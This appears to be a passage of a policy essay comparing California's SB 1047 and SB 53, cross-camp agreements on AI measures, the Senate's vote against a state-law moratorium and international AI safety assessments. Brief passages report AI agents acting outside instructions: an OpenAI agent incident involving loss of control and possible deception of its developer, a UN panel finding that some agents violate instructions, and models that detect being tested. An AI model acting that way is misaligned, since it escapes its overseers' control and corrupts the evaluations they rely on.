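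Some of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53. It still selects models by computing power, regardless of how people use them. Its revenue threshold excludes small companies from most of the duties, although Newsom had warned that small models could be the dangerous ones and the working group had advised against such measures of company size. The legislature conceded in the bill that models from smaller companies might need another law later. The computing threshold is also harder to change under SB 53. A state agency could have changed it by regulation under SB 1047, but the Department of Technology can now only recommend a change to the legislature.

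The state gave up a good deal of protection for this. If a company's own tests show that a model is dangerous, the state can't use SB 53 to stop its release unless the release breaks the company's framework, and even then the penalty is a fine of at most $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2%. Since companies must follow what they publish, they also have a reason to promise little. Anthropic had warned in a 2024 letter that if the law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Bengio and Hinton had called SB 1047 the bare minimum, and by that standard SB 53 falls short.

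SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in a few respects. SB 1047 reserved its large fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 allows a fine for a missing or misleading document even if nobody gets hurt. SB 53 also requires companies to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

### Who changed sides

The most important change of position was Newsom's, who vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as "commonsense guardrails" that would protect the public and help innovation. Anthropic, which had cautiously approved of SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 outright. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly settled for SB 53, the weaker bill. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety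 Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) described the veto as the loss of the country's "most promising opportunity" for guardrails, and a year later the group co-sponsored SB 53.

The trade associations' positions hardly changed. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists eight organisations against the bill, including CalChamber, TechNet and the Business Software Alliance. No AI developer is on the list, but some may have let their associations object for them. In its statement on the veto, CalChamber (2024) had called efforts to promote AI safety through regulation "critical" and said that SB 1047 "missed the mark". It still opposed SB 53 after legislators had dropped the liability, shutdown and identity rules it had attacked, so those rules can't have been its only reason. It had also wanted a national approach, which no state bill could provide.

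Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 53, complaining of impractical burdens and forced disclosure, and still described the risks as hypothetical scenarios that might not reflect what AI can really do. This is weak evidence against solution aversion. If the group's doubts came from dislike of SB 1047, a much milder bill should have weakened them, but the group disliked SB 53 too. Part of its letter attacked a $100 million threshold that is not in the final law, apparently because the letter addressed an earlier version.

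### Why the second bill became law

The legislature passed both bills, so the question is why the same governor made a different decision on each. The Senate approved SB 1047 by 30 votes to 9, according to the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, and SB 53 by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Support in the Assembly grew from 48 votes for SB 1047 to 59 for SB 53, as recorded in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), but SB 1047 had passed without the extra votes.

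The simplest explanation is that SB 53 required less of developers. That would explain why Newsom accepted the computing threshold in 2025 after criticising it at length in 2024. A poorly targeted threshold does much less damage when developers whose models cross it have to publish documents than when they face audits, liability and a possible ban on release.

Stronger evidence of danger probably helped SB 53, since Newsom had asked for an empirical basis and the working group supplied one. But he already accepted the danger when he vetoed SB 1047. And if evidence had been decisive, SB 53 should have been at least as strict as SB 1047, but it was weaker.

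National politics had changed too. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047 pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence that Washington was already acting. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump had rescinded that order, and some Republicans in Congress had tried to override state AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom's signing statement stressed the lack of a comprehensive federal framework. That lack better explains why he wanted a state law in 2025 than why he wanted SB 53 in particular, because it would also have been a reason to sign SB 1047.

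Companies may also have preferred one tolerable standard to many. SB 53 overrides new local rules on catastrophic risk and allows the state to accept equivalent federal incident reporting instead of its own. It also makes competitors publish what the more careful companies were already publishing. This might explain why the big developers stayed silent, but their trade associations' opposition shows that the industry as a whole was not asking for the law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expected more laws like SB 53 because broader state bills had failed when business and the federal government resisted them. By that explanation, transparency rules pass partly because opponents don't think they are worth fighting.

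The milder remedy explains most of the difference, in my reading of no single document but of which objections disappeared and which remained.

 

It would have been a cleaner test if the legislature had sent Newsom SB 1047 again in 2025. If he had signed it, that would have meant the evidence or the politics had changed his mind. Without that test, nobody can rule out that he would have accepted a bill stricter than SB 53. In 2024, Newsom, Wiener, Anthropic and OpenAI all said the danger was serious, but that agreement was not enough to produce a law.

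### New York, Illinois and the evidence so far

Two other states have since passed similar laws, and each includes a requirement that California gave up. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, the deadline in SB 1047. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

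Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, that both states were already considering bills that would require published safety protocols and annual audits. SB 53, a mild law, seems to have made stricter ones easier to pass, but California may have influenced their final wording more than the decision to legislate.

There is little public evidence on whether SB 53 has made AI safer. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower complaints are not due until January 2027. These summaries will be anonymous and combined, so readers may not learn which company had which problem.

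SB 53's reporting rule might not have covered the July 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Without death or injury, the model must have deceived its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and a company could dispute whether that happened. SB 1047's definition was broader and included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Even if the incident had qualified under SB 53, the 15 days to report it would have started only when OpenAI noticed it, nearly two weeks in. The state might therefore have learned of the incident almost a month after it began.

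The number of reports will also be hard to interpret. A low count could mean that serious incidents are rare, that the definition excludes most of them or that companies aren't reporting them. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even with some compulsory reporting systems, such as those for adverse reactions to vaccines. Independent audits could help show which explanation is right, but the first that Illinois requires are more than a year away.

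## Measures backed by people who disagree about the danger

California's working group recommended measures that people could support regardless of their views on the danger, and some of those measures became law. Lawyers call this kind of agreement, in which people support a measure for different reasons, "incompletely theorized."

The term "incompletely theorized agreement" comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he described how people in legal disputes agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, and leave out any larger principle the decision doesn't need. For example, two judges may agree that police need a warrant to search a phone, although one thinks privacy is a basic right and the other mainly distrusts the police. If people start to quarrel over an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein thought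 this habit kept societies stable and let people who differ deeply show one another respect.

People can also agree on an abstract principle and disagree about particular cases. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech as an example and argues that such agreements make it possible to write constitutions. The May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was an agreement of this kind, so Sam Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky could both sign it. But the signatories may disagree once someone turns the principle into a rule.

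### Stix and Maas on AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to AI. They were worried about the split between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who fear much more advanced systems. They recommended such an agreement when the two sides share an urgent practical problem and nobody is likely to resolve the underlying disagreement soon.

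Stix and Maas give the example of publishing AI research that criminals or others could misuse. Some people want researchers to be more careful because of fraud and misinformation, and others because they fear what open development of advanced AI could lead to. Both groups can support the same norms. Stix and Maas also suggest rules on military AI, on disinformation and on tools that let governments or companies manipulate what people believe. If the groups worked together on such measures, policymakers would hear from one community with joint proposals instead of from rival interest groups. Rules that don't depend on a forecast of AI progress should also last longer, because a wrong forecast won't make them obsolete.

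Advocates of unity cite earlier technologies as evidence that it helps. A public quarrel in 2003 gave people a crude picture of nanotechnology as a deeply divided field. By contrast, biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA, and scientists who opposed anti-missile systems helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited them. But the scientists who opposed anti-missile systems had also worked out a new understanding of nuclear deterrence and taught it to officials. They agreed on the danger as well as the remedy, so their success is poor evidence about groups that agree only on the remedy.

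Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement may collapse without warning, because the parties never work out where it ends. In the earlier example, the transparency law costs 1 and is worth 20 to Ann and 2 to Cara, who thinks the danger is a tenth as likely as Ann does. Suppose legislators add audits, so that the law costs 5 and removes 40% of the risk instead of 20%. It is now worth 40 to Ann and 4 to Cara. Ann prefers the new version, but Cara votes against it because it costs more than it is worth to her.

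Stix and Maas also call such agreements a "stopgap". Two groups that settle early on one policy may never have the conversation that would have led both to prefer another. If the wording is loose, the groups may end up agreeing only that developers should be responsible. Stix and Maas consider this the worst outcome because it produces no policy and makes the disagreement harder to discuss. They advise people to agree on something as concrete as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

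*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two prerequisites for benefiting from AI: people must keep meaningful agency as they live alongside it, and the world must stay stable enough to make that possible. Hardly anyone would object to these, but they are only a starting point for agreement, because a legislature couldn't enact either one as it stands.

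Another difficulty, which Stix and Maas acknowledge, is that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent. Someone who thinks AI will do little harm for decades has no reason to act before the argument about the danger is settled. So even people who agree to set that argument aside must first agree that action is needed soon.

### Two forecasts and one list of measures

In April 2025 two groups published widely read and almost opposite accounts of where AI was going. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet.

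Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think that progress will speed up sharply once AI can do AI research by itself, and that superintelligence may well follow within a decade. They fear that people won't be able to control such systems without first solving alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend. In their view, other safeguards would fail as the systems became more superhuman.

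Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change the world, but gradually. They think a high score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI, is a poor guide to how easily AI could take over a real job. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. They argue that AI that improves itself would still have to learn from the real world, which would limit how fast it improves. They also think people can manage AI with safeguards other than alignment. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response from the *AI 2027* side, rejects nearly all of this, including the idea that control without alignment is enough.

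The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post by the blogger oliviahelens, summarises the Narayanan–Kapoor essay as arguing that governments should try to reduce uncertainty and make society resilient, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. Someone who holds that view won't accept a slowdown as a low-risk precaution, because they see the slowdown itself as dangerous.

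Yet in late 2025 the five of them published a joint text with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had written the first draft. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* traces it to a two-day workshop that Carlini, Larsen and Kapoor attended in July 2025 at CSET, a research centre in Washington. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised that they couldn't find any.

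Much of the joint text is about facts and forecasts. All six agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, and that it might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They thought "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, only faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029.

Both sides also agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. The second point was a small concession for Narayanan and Kapoor, because it applies only if strong AGI arrives in that decade, which they consider unlikely.

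The table sets out four of the measures they agreed on, with the question that each leaves open.

| Measure | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose safety measures, admit independent auditors and protect whistleblowers | Could reveal a dangerous leap in abilities | Useful even if no such leap comes | What happens if an auditor finds a dangerous model? |
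| Develop safeguards that work without alignment | Enough only for weaker systems | Will help manage AI's effects | Should anyone build systems that might defeat the safeguards? |
| Keep AI from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons | Might hand over some control later, after rigorous proof of safety | Expect controlling AI to remain work for people | When could the rule end? |
| Governments watch for rapid self-improvement in secret | Expect rapid gains | Expect obstacles to slow it | What should a government do if it finds this happening? |

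They also supported alignment research, more technical expertise in government and, with some caution, the spread of AI through the economy.

In the joint text, each side left out the remedy that depends most on its own forecast. The text doesn't propose a pause, a limit on training, a treaty or any other way of slowing development. Those measures make sense only if the danger is large enough to justify them, and the two sides disagree about that. The text also doesn't state that resilience would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, which the Normal Technology view implies.

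Agreeing on the list was easier because the companies that would have to pay for the measures weren't among the signatories. The authors also didn't specify who would audit the companies, which companies the rules would cover or what the penalties would be. Still, they asked for independent audits, which California dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53. If people with such different forecasts can agree on audits, disagreement about the danger can't be the whole reason that SB 53 lacks them. The cost to companies, and the companies' influence, probably mattered too.

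### How the two sides have moved since

When the joint text appeared, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland had median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, two to four years later than in April 2025. Their forecasts soon became earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier. The change in November was much larger. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the shared forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

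They have also returned to the remedies that the joint text left out. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and *How to pace the US frontier* in August. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, and by November Lifland wanted a pause.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem not to have changed their view by June 2026, when they still described the subject of their newsletter as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". A one-line description is weak evidence of what they think about particular developments. But their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology had already explained why it was hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, so there was no reason to expect the joint text to bring the two views together.

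The shared forecast therefore lasted about a year. The shared measures are more likely to last because they never depended on the forecast. Someone who now expects strong AGI in 2027 has more reason to want audits, and people who still expect it to take decades have the same reasons they had before.

### The Senate's vote on state AI laws

Unlike authors, who can publish an agreement whenever they like, legislators have to vote, often against their own party or donors. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. This was attempted preemption, the use of a federal law or order to override state laws. A later version would have denied states money from a $42 billion broadband programme if they enforced their AI laws, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming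 99-1 Vote*, a release from the Democratic side of the Senate Commerce Committee.

Supporters of the AI provision in Trump's tax bill said that differing state laws would be expensive to comply with and would slow innovation. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the provision was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and that the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it. But the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July 2025.

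The opponents of the ban on state AI laws had little else in common. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes an alliance that included Bernie Sanders, union leaders, Steve Bannon and religious conservatives. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator and former teacher, wanted to save a law her state had just passed to protect children. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, had voted for the bill in the House without knowing it contained the ban, which she called a violation of states' rights. Seventeen Republican governors supported "American AI dominance" but objected to losing the power to protect their citizens.

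Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the Republican side of the final amendment. According to TIME (2025), her two main concerns were protecting the Nashville music industry and keeping children safe online. Tennessee's ELVIS Act bars people from using AI to copy an artist's voice or likeness without permission. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* includes complaints from a dockworkers' union about automation and from a road safety group about driverless cars.

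People who worry about AI catastrophes also opposed the ban, for reasons that most of these groups never mentioned. *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows an incompletely theorized agreement with Blackburn. It complains that she is "focusing on the wrong threats" when she talks about child safety, but agrees with her about the vote: if Congress can't do the job, it shouldn't stop others from doing it.

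The vote count exaggerates how united the Senate was. Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main sponsor, voted to remove it once he had lost. Republicans held 53 seats, so they could lose only three votes if every Democrat opposed the ban. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, counts four Republican senators who had opposed the provision loudly from the start, including Blackburn. The contest over the ban was therefore close, and Blackburn's vote may have decided it.

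Two days before the vote, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban on state AI laws to five years and exempt laws on her main concerns, children's safety and people's images and likenesses. A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) objected that states would have to show that an exempted law put no "undue" or "disproportionate burden" on AI, even though many such laws burden AI on purpose. Bannon and others protested to Blackburn's office, and she withdrew from the agreement within a day.

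The coalition survived partly because Cruz's exemptions were badly drafted. If they had protected children and musicians, Blackburn might have kept to the deal, and states would have lost the power to regulate catastrophic risks for five years. People who agree only on a remedy are easy to divide, because an opponent can satisfy some of them without giving the others anything.

### Preemption after the vote

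Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans in Congress were circulating new preemption language in November. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also used the order to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money.

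Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

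Colorado had already rewritten its law in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. The new version relies on notices, and EPIC complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have influenced the rewrite even though no court had ruled on them, but the state might have softened its law anyway. Other states, by contrast, were increasingly regulating AI by June, six months after Trump had warned them not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

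Congress has passed no preemption law. Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte of California and the Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, proposed the closest thing to a bargain on 4 June 2026. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that their 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to undergo audits twice a year. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) notes that the draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law.

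Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to the draft within days. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". By November, Trahan had proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

### Whether a coalition that can block a law can write one

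In July 2025 every opponent of the ban wanted to leave state laws alone. Paxton could keep her child safety law and Blackburn her protection for musicians, and neither had to weigh the drawbacks of the other's law. To support a federal law, they would have to decide what it should cover and which state laws it should replace.

Opponents of the ban on state AI laws disagree about what federal law should do. *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025) defends state laws only until Congress passes federal ones that override them, and names Blackburn's bills on children's safety, artists' likenesses and privacy. None of those bills is about losing control of AI. Greene objected to the ban on principle, as an attack on states' rights, so a good federal law might not satisfy her. Maria Cantwell, Blackburn's Democratic partner on the amendment to remove the ban, wanted a federal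 framework that would protect consumers and also speed up American leadership in AI, which many of Bannon's allies would dislike.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft was a test of whether people who disagree about the danger could compromise. It included audits for those who feared the most capable models, but unions and consumer groups would have had to give up new state protections. They refused, and even a group that cared about advanced AI didn't think the audits justified that concession. The coalition had again stopped a bill without agreeing on one it could support.

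Voting rules explain some of this. The ban was part of a budget bill, so its opponents needed only a simple majority to remove it. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature. Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill must still survive a veto by a president who wants light regulation. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, which would be difficult even for a coalition that agreed about the danger. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think a federal standard is possible but don't expect the patchwork of state laws to end.

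Congress has also written AI laws when the target was narrow. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which targets sexual deepfakes made without consent, with wide support from both parties. Legislators didn't have to agree on how powerful AI would become to see that those images were wrong. The act isn't a good model for a law on frontier AI, because how much that law should require depends on how large the danger is.

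### Whether such agreements are worth having

Critics of agreement without shared reasons expect it to produce weak measures. The joint text and Ann and Cara's law both fit that expectation. The text leaves out every measure that would slow AI development, and the law can be no more burdensome than the less worried of the two will accept. The Senate vote is an exception. It defeated something that the White House and some of the world's largest companies wanted, because most members of the coalition gave up nothing by defending existing laws.

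Sponsors can win votes for a stronger law from people who disagree about the danger by giving them other reasons to support it. Suppose the law with audits is worth 4 to Cara, and she weighs its drawbacks at 5. If it also protected musicians, which she values at 3, it would be worth 7 to her and she would accept the drawbacks. Legislators make such trades all the time. The risk is that the bill would then pass because it protects musicians, and its sponsors could later drop the audits without losing her vote.

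Supporters of these agreements reply that a weak measure can gain time, and there is good evidence for this. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months after the Senate vote, and New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. Under the ten-year ban, states could have lost their broadband money for enforcing laws like these. The child safety groups and musicians who helped defeat the ban probably did more for laws on catastrophic risk than they intended.

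The laws have also started to create institutions. Illinois will need auditors who know how to examine a frontier developer, and California already has an office that receives incident reports. If legislators later decide that the danger is greater than they thought, they can give these bodies more power, which is quicker than creating new ones. An institution can also become an excuse for doing no more. Stix and Maas feared this when they warned that an early agreement could cut off debate.

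Information about AI progress would be more useful if the two sides said beforehand what would change their minds. The two groups behind the joint text were working on measurements that would help show which of their two futures was approaching. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to build better versions of itself. The two groups could therefore agree that if audits found AI doing nearly all of a company's research and progress speeding up as a result, both would support a specified limit on development. They haven't, and without such an agreement each side can interpret the same audit as consistent with its own forecast.

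The audits that Illinois requires begin in 2028. Whether that is soon enough depends on who is right about the danger, a question the parties agreed to set aside. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, can wait for several rounds of audits and adjust the rules. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, the first audit will come too late to serve as a warning.

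## International attempts to agree on the facts first

The six people who wrote the joint text on AI's future and the senators who removed the ban on state AI laws each agreed on measures by setting aside how dangerous AI is. Governments have also tried asking scientists to establish the facts first, leaving the argument about remedies for later. They borrowed the idea from climate policy, where the United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the science for all its members.

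### How the climate panel separates assessment from policy

Governments and organisations nominate scientists for each IPCC report, and a bureau of experts chooses the authors, balancing regions and disciplines. One group assesses the physics of the climate, a second the effects of warming, and a third the ways to reduce emissions. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, explains that IPCC authors try to reach agreement by debate rather than by vote. If they can't agree, they describe the rival interpretations or state their uncertainty in standard terms. "Very likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 90%.

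Governments return at the end to edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the evidence. Once governments have approved a finding, they aren't supposed to reopen it in climate negotiations.

The IPCC calls its work policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Its third group still assesses remedies, estimating what different measures would achieve and cost. The IPCC helps governments estimate *p*, *e* and part of *C* in the rule for backing a remedy, but leaves them to decide whether the remedy is worth it.

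This procedure has drawbacks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, each cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. Bommasani also cites critics who think the search for consensus plays down extreme possibilities, because scientists agree more easily on expected outcomes. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any rapid acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, which scientists didn't understand well enough to estimate. As Bommasani notes, AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a similar procedure for AI could lead to reports that play down the most important risks.

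### The International AI Safety Report

The closest equivalent for frontier AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. The British government commissioned it, and the government's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition, came out in February and makes no specific policy recommendations.

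Governments have much less influence over this report than over the IPCC's. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, but these gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the text. This allowed a new edition after 13 months. But governments can more easily ignore findings they haven't approved. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second, while China nominated an adviser.

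The contributors include people on opposite sides of the debate about AI's dangers. Sayash Kapoor, who considers AI a normal technology, was one of the writers. Geoffrey Hinton and Thomas Dietterich were senior advisers. Dietterich had refused to answer the 2023 survey about extinction because of its assumptions. The report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor, so contributing to it doesn't imply endorsing every finding.

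The UK government said an earlier interim version highlighted areas of uncertainty, consensus and dissent. The 2026 edition does this mostly by stating what the evidence supports and then what remains uncertain.

| Subject | What the writers treat as established | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | AI is improving quickly but still fails at some simple tasks | Whether progress will slow, continue or speed up dramatically by 2030 |
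| Cyberattacks | Criminals and groups linked to governments use AI | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
| Biological weapons | AI can give expert-level laboratory instructions | How far practical obstacles still stop people from making weapons |
| Jobs | AI will probably automate many kinds of mental work | Whether new jobs will make up for those lost |
| Loss of control | Systems available in 2025 couldn't cause it, but were gaining relevant abilities | Whether later systems could |

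The middle column is mostly about the present and the right-hand column mostly about the future. The guests in the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues divided in much the same way. The writers have therefore recorded agreement mainly where there was already little disagreement. Their record still helps a minister who doesn't know which claims are safe to repeat, but it won't bring someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% closer to someone who puts it at 20%.

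### The UN panel and the Singapore Consensus

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel with a broader remit. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 40 members from all regions, including the United States, China and Russia. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Its preliminary report of July 2026 covers farming, schools and human rights as well as loss of control. Members affirm that they broadly agree with the findings, but they need not endorse every point. The panel found that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that some already violate them.

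Governments disagreed about how closely to supervise the panel. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that developing countries wanted a way to guide the panel and more say over who joined, while richer countries fiercely opposed any means for governments to influence it. Governments agreed more widely on keeping technology companies at a distance, although four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

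The panel has adopted the IPCC's promise not to prescribe policy, but doesn't always keep it. Its members make policy judgements when they write that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that a ban on all generative AI for minors would conflict with beneficial uses in education and health. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went straight from the findings to a call for action, telling governments "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reports.

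Even the panel's definition of AI was disputed. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that it describes what AI systems do without mentioning the people who build and train them. If readers think of AI as something that appears on its own, they may be slower to hold its developers responsible. Because diagnosing a problem includes deciding who is to blame, a definition meant to be neutral can favour some remedies over others.

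The Singapore Consensus avoids much of this by covering only what researchers should work on. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who call it "not a policy document", wrote it after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part, as did employees of Alibaba and Huawei. Their priorities include safety tests that work even when a model can detect that it is being tested, safeguards that people can't remove from open models, and clearly defined red lines.

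Rivals can agree on such a list because, as Bengio and colleagues argue, sharing safety research gives up little or no competitive advantage. The list is also an incompletely theorized agreement, one that people can support for different reasons. A researcher who fears extinction and a company that wants agents its customers can trust may want the same tests.

But a research agenda helps only if the obstacle is a lack of knowledge. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. For sexual images made without consent, they say the science is fairly mature and the main problem is getting companies to adopt it. Governments would have to decide whether to force companies to use these methods, the kind of question the Singapore Consensus leaves out.

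Bengio helped lead all three efforts, so the three documents provide less independent confirmation than documents from three separate groups would. He also signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and someone who dislikes the prohibition may suspect that the assessment of the risks was written to support it. The range of co-authors partly answers that suspicion, but the reports would be harder to dismiss if their chair had taken no public position on a ban.

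### What governments signed

Governments agreed early about the risks of AI. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration committed them to study the risks together and keep meeting, but it didn't limit what anyone could build.

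In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough to address national security. The refusals don't show that both governments had abandoned the Bletchley diagnosis, because Britain, unlike the United States, was objecting that the statement neglected part of safety.

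A shared assessment of the risks can achieve little against a change of government. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit. In 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris had said the United States wanted to address the full range of AI risks, including threats to all of humanity. The American position changed mainly because Donald Trump won an election, not because scientists had found that AI was safer.

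India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and other developing countries, safety is closely tied to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data is essential. A government can accept all the findings about frontier risks and still worry more about missing out on AI's benefits.

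### The United States and China

American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so any agreement to limit them depends on those two countries. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

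The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. Joe Biden and Xi had been more precise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

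"Guardrails" could mean anything from a telephone hotline to a limit on training, so each president can claim agreement without giving anything up. The incident channel is more concrete, and if both governments used it, they would at least be arguing about the same events.

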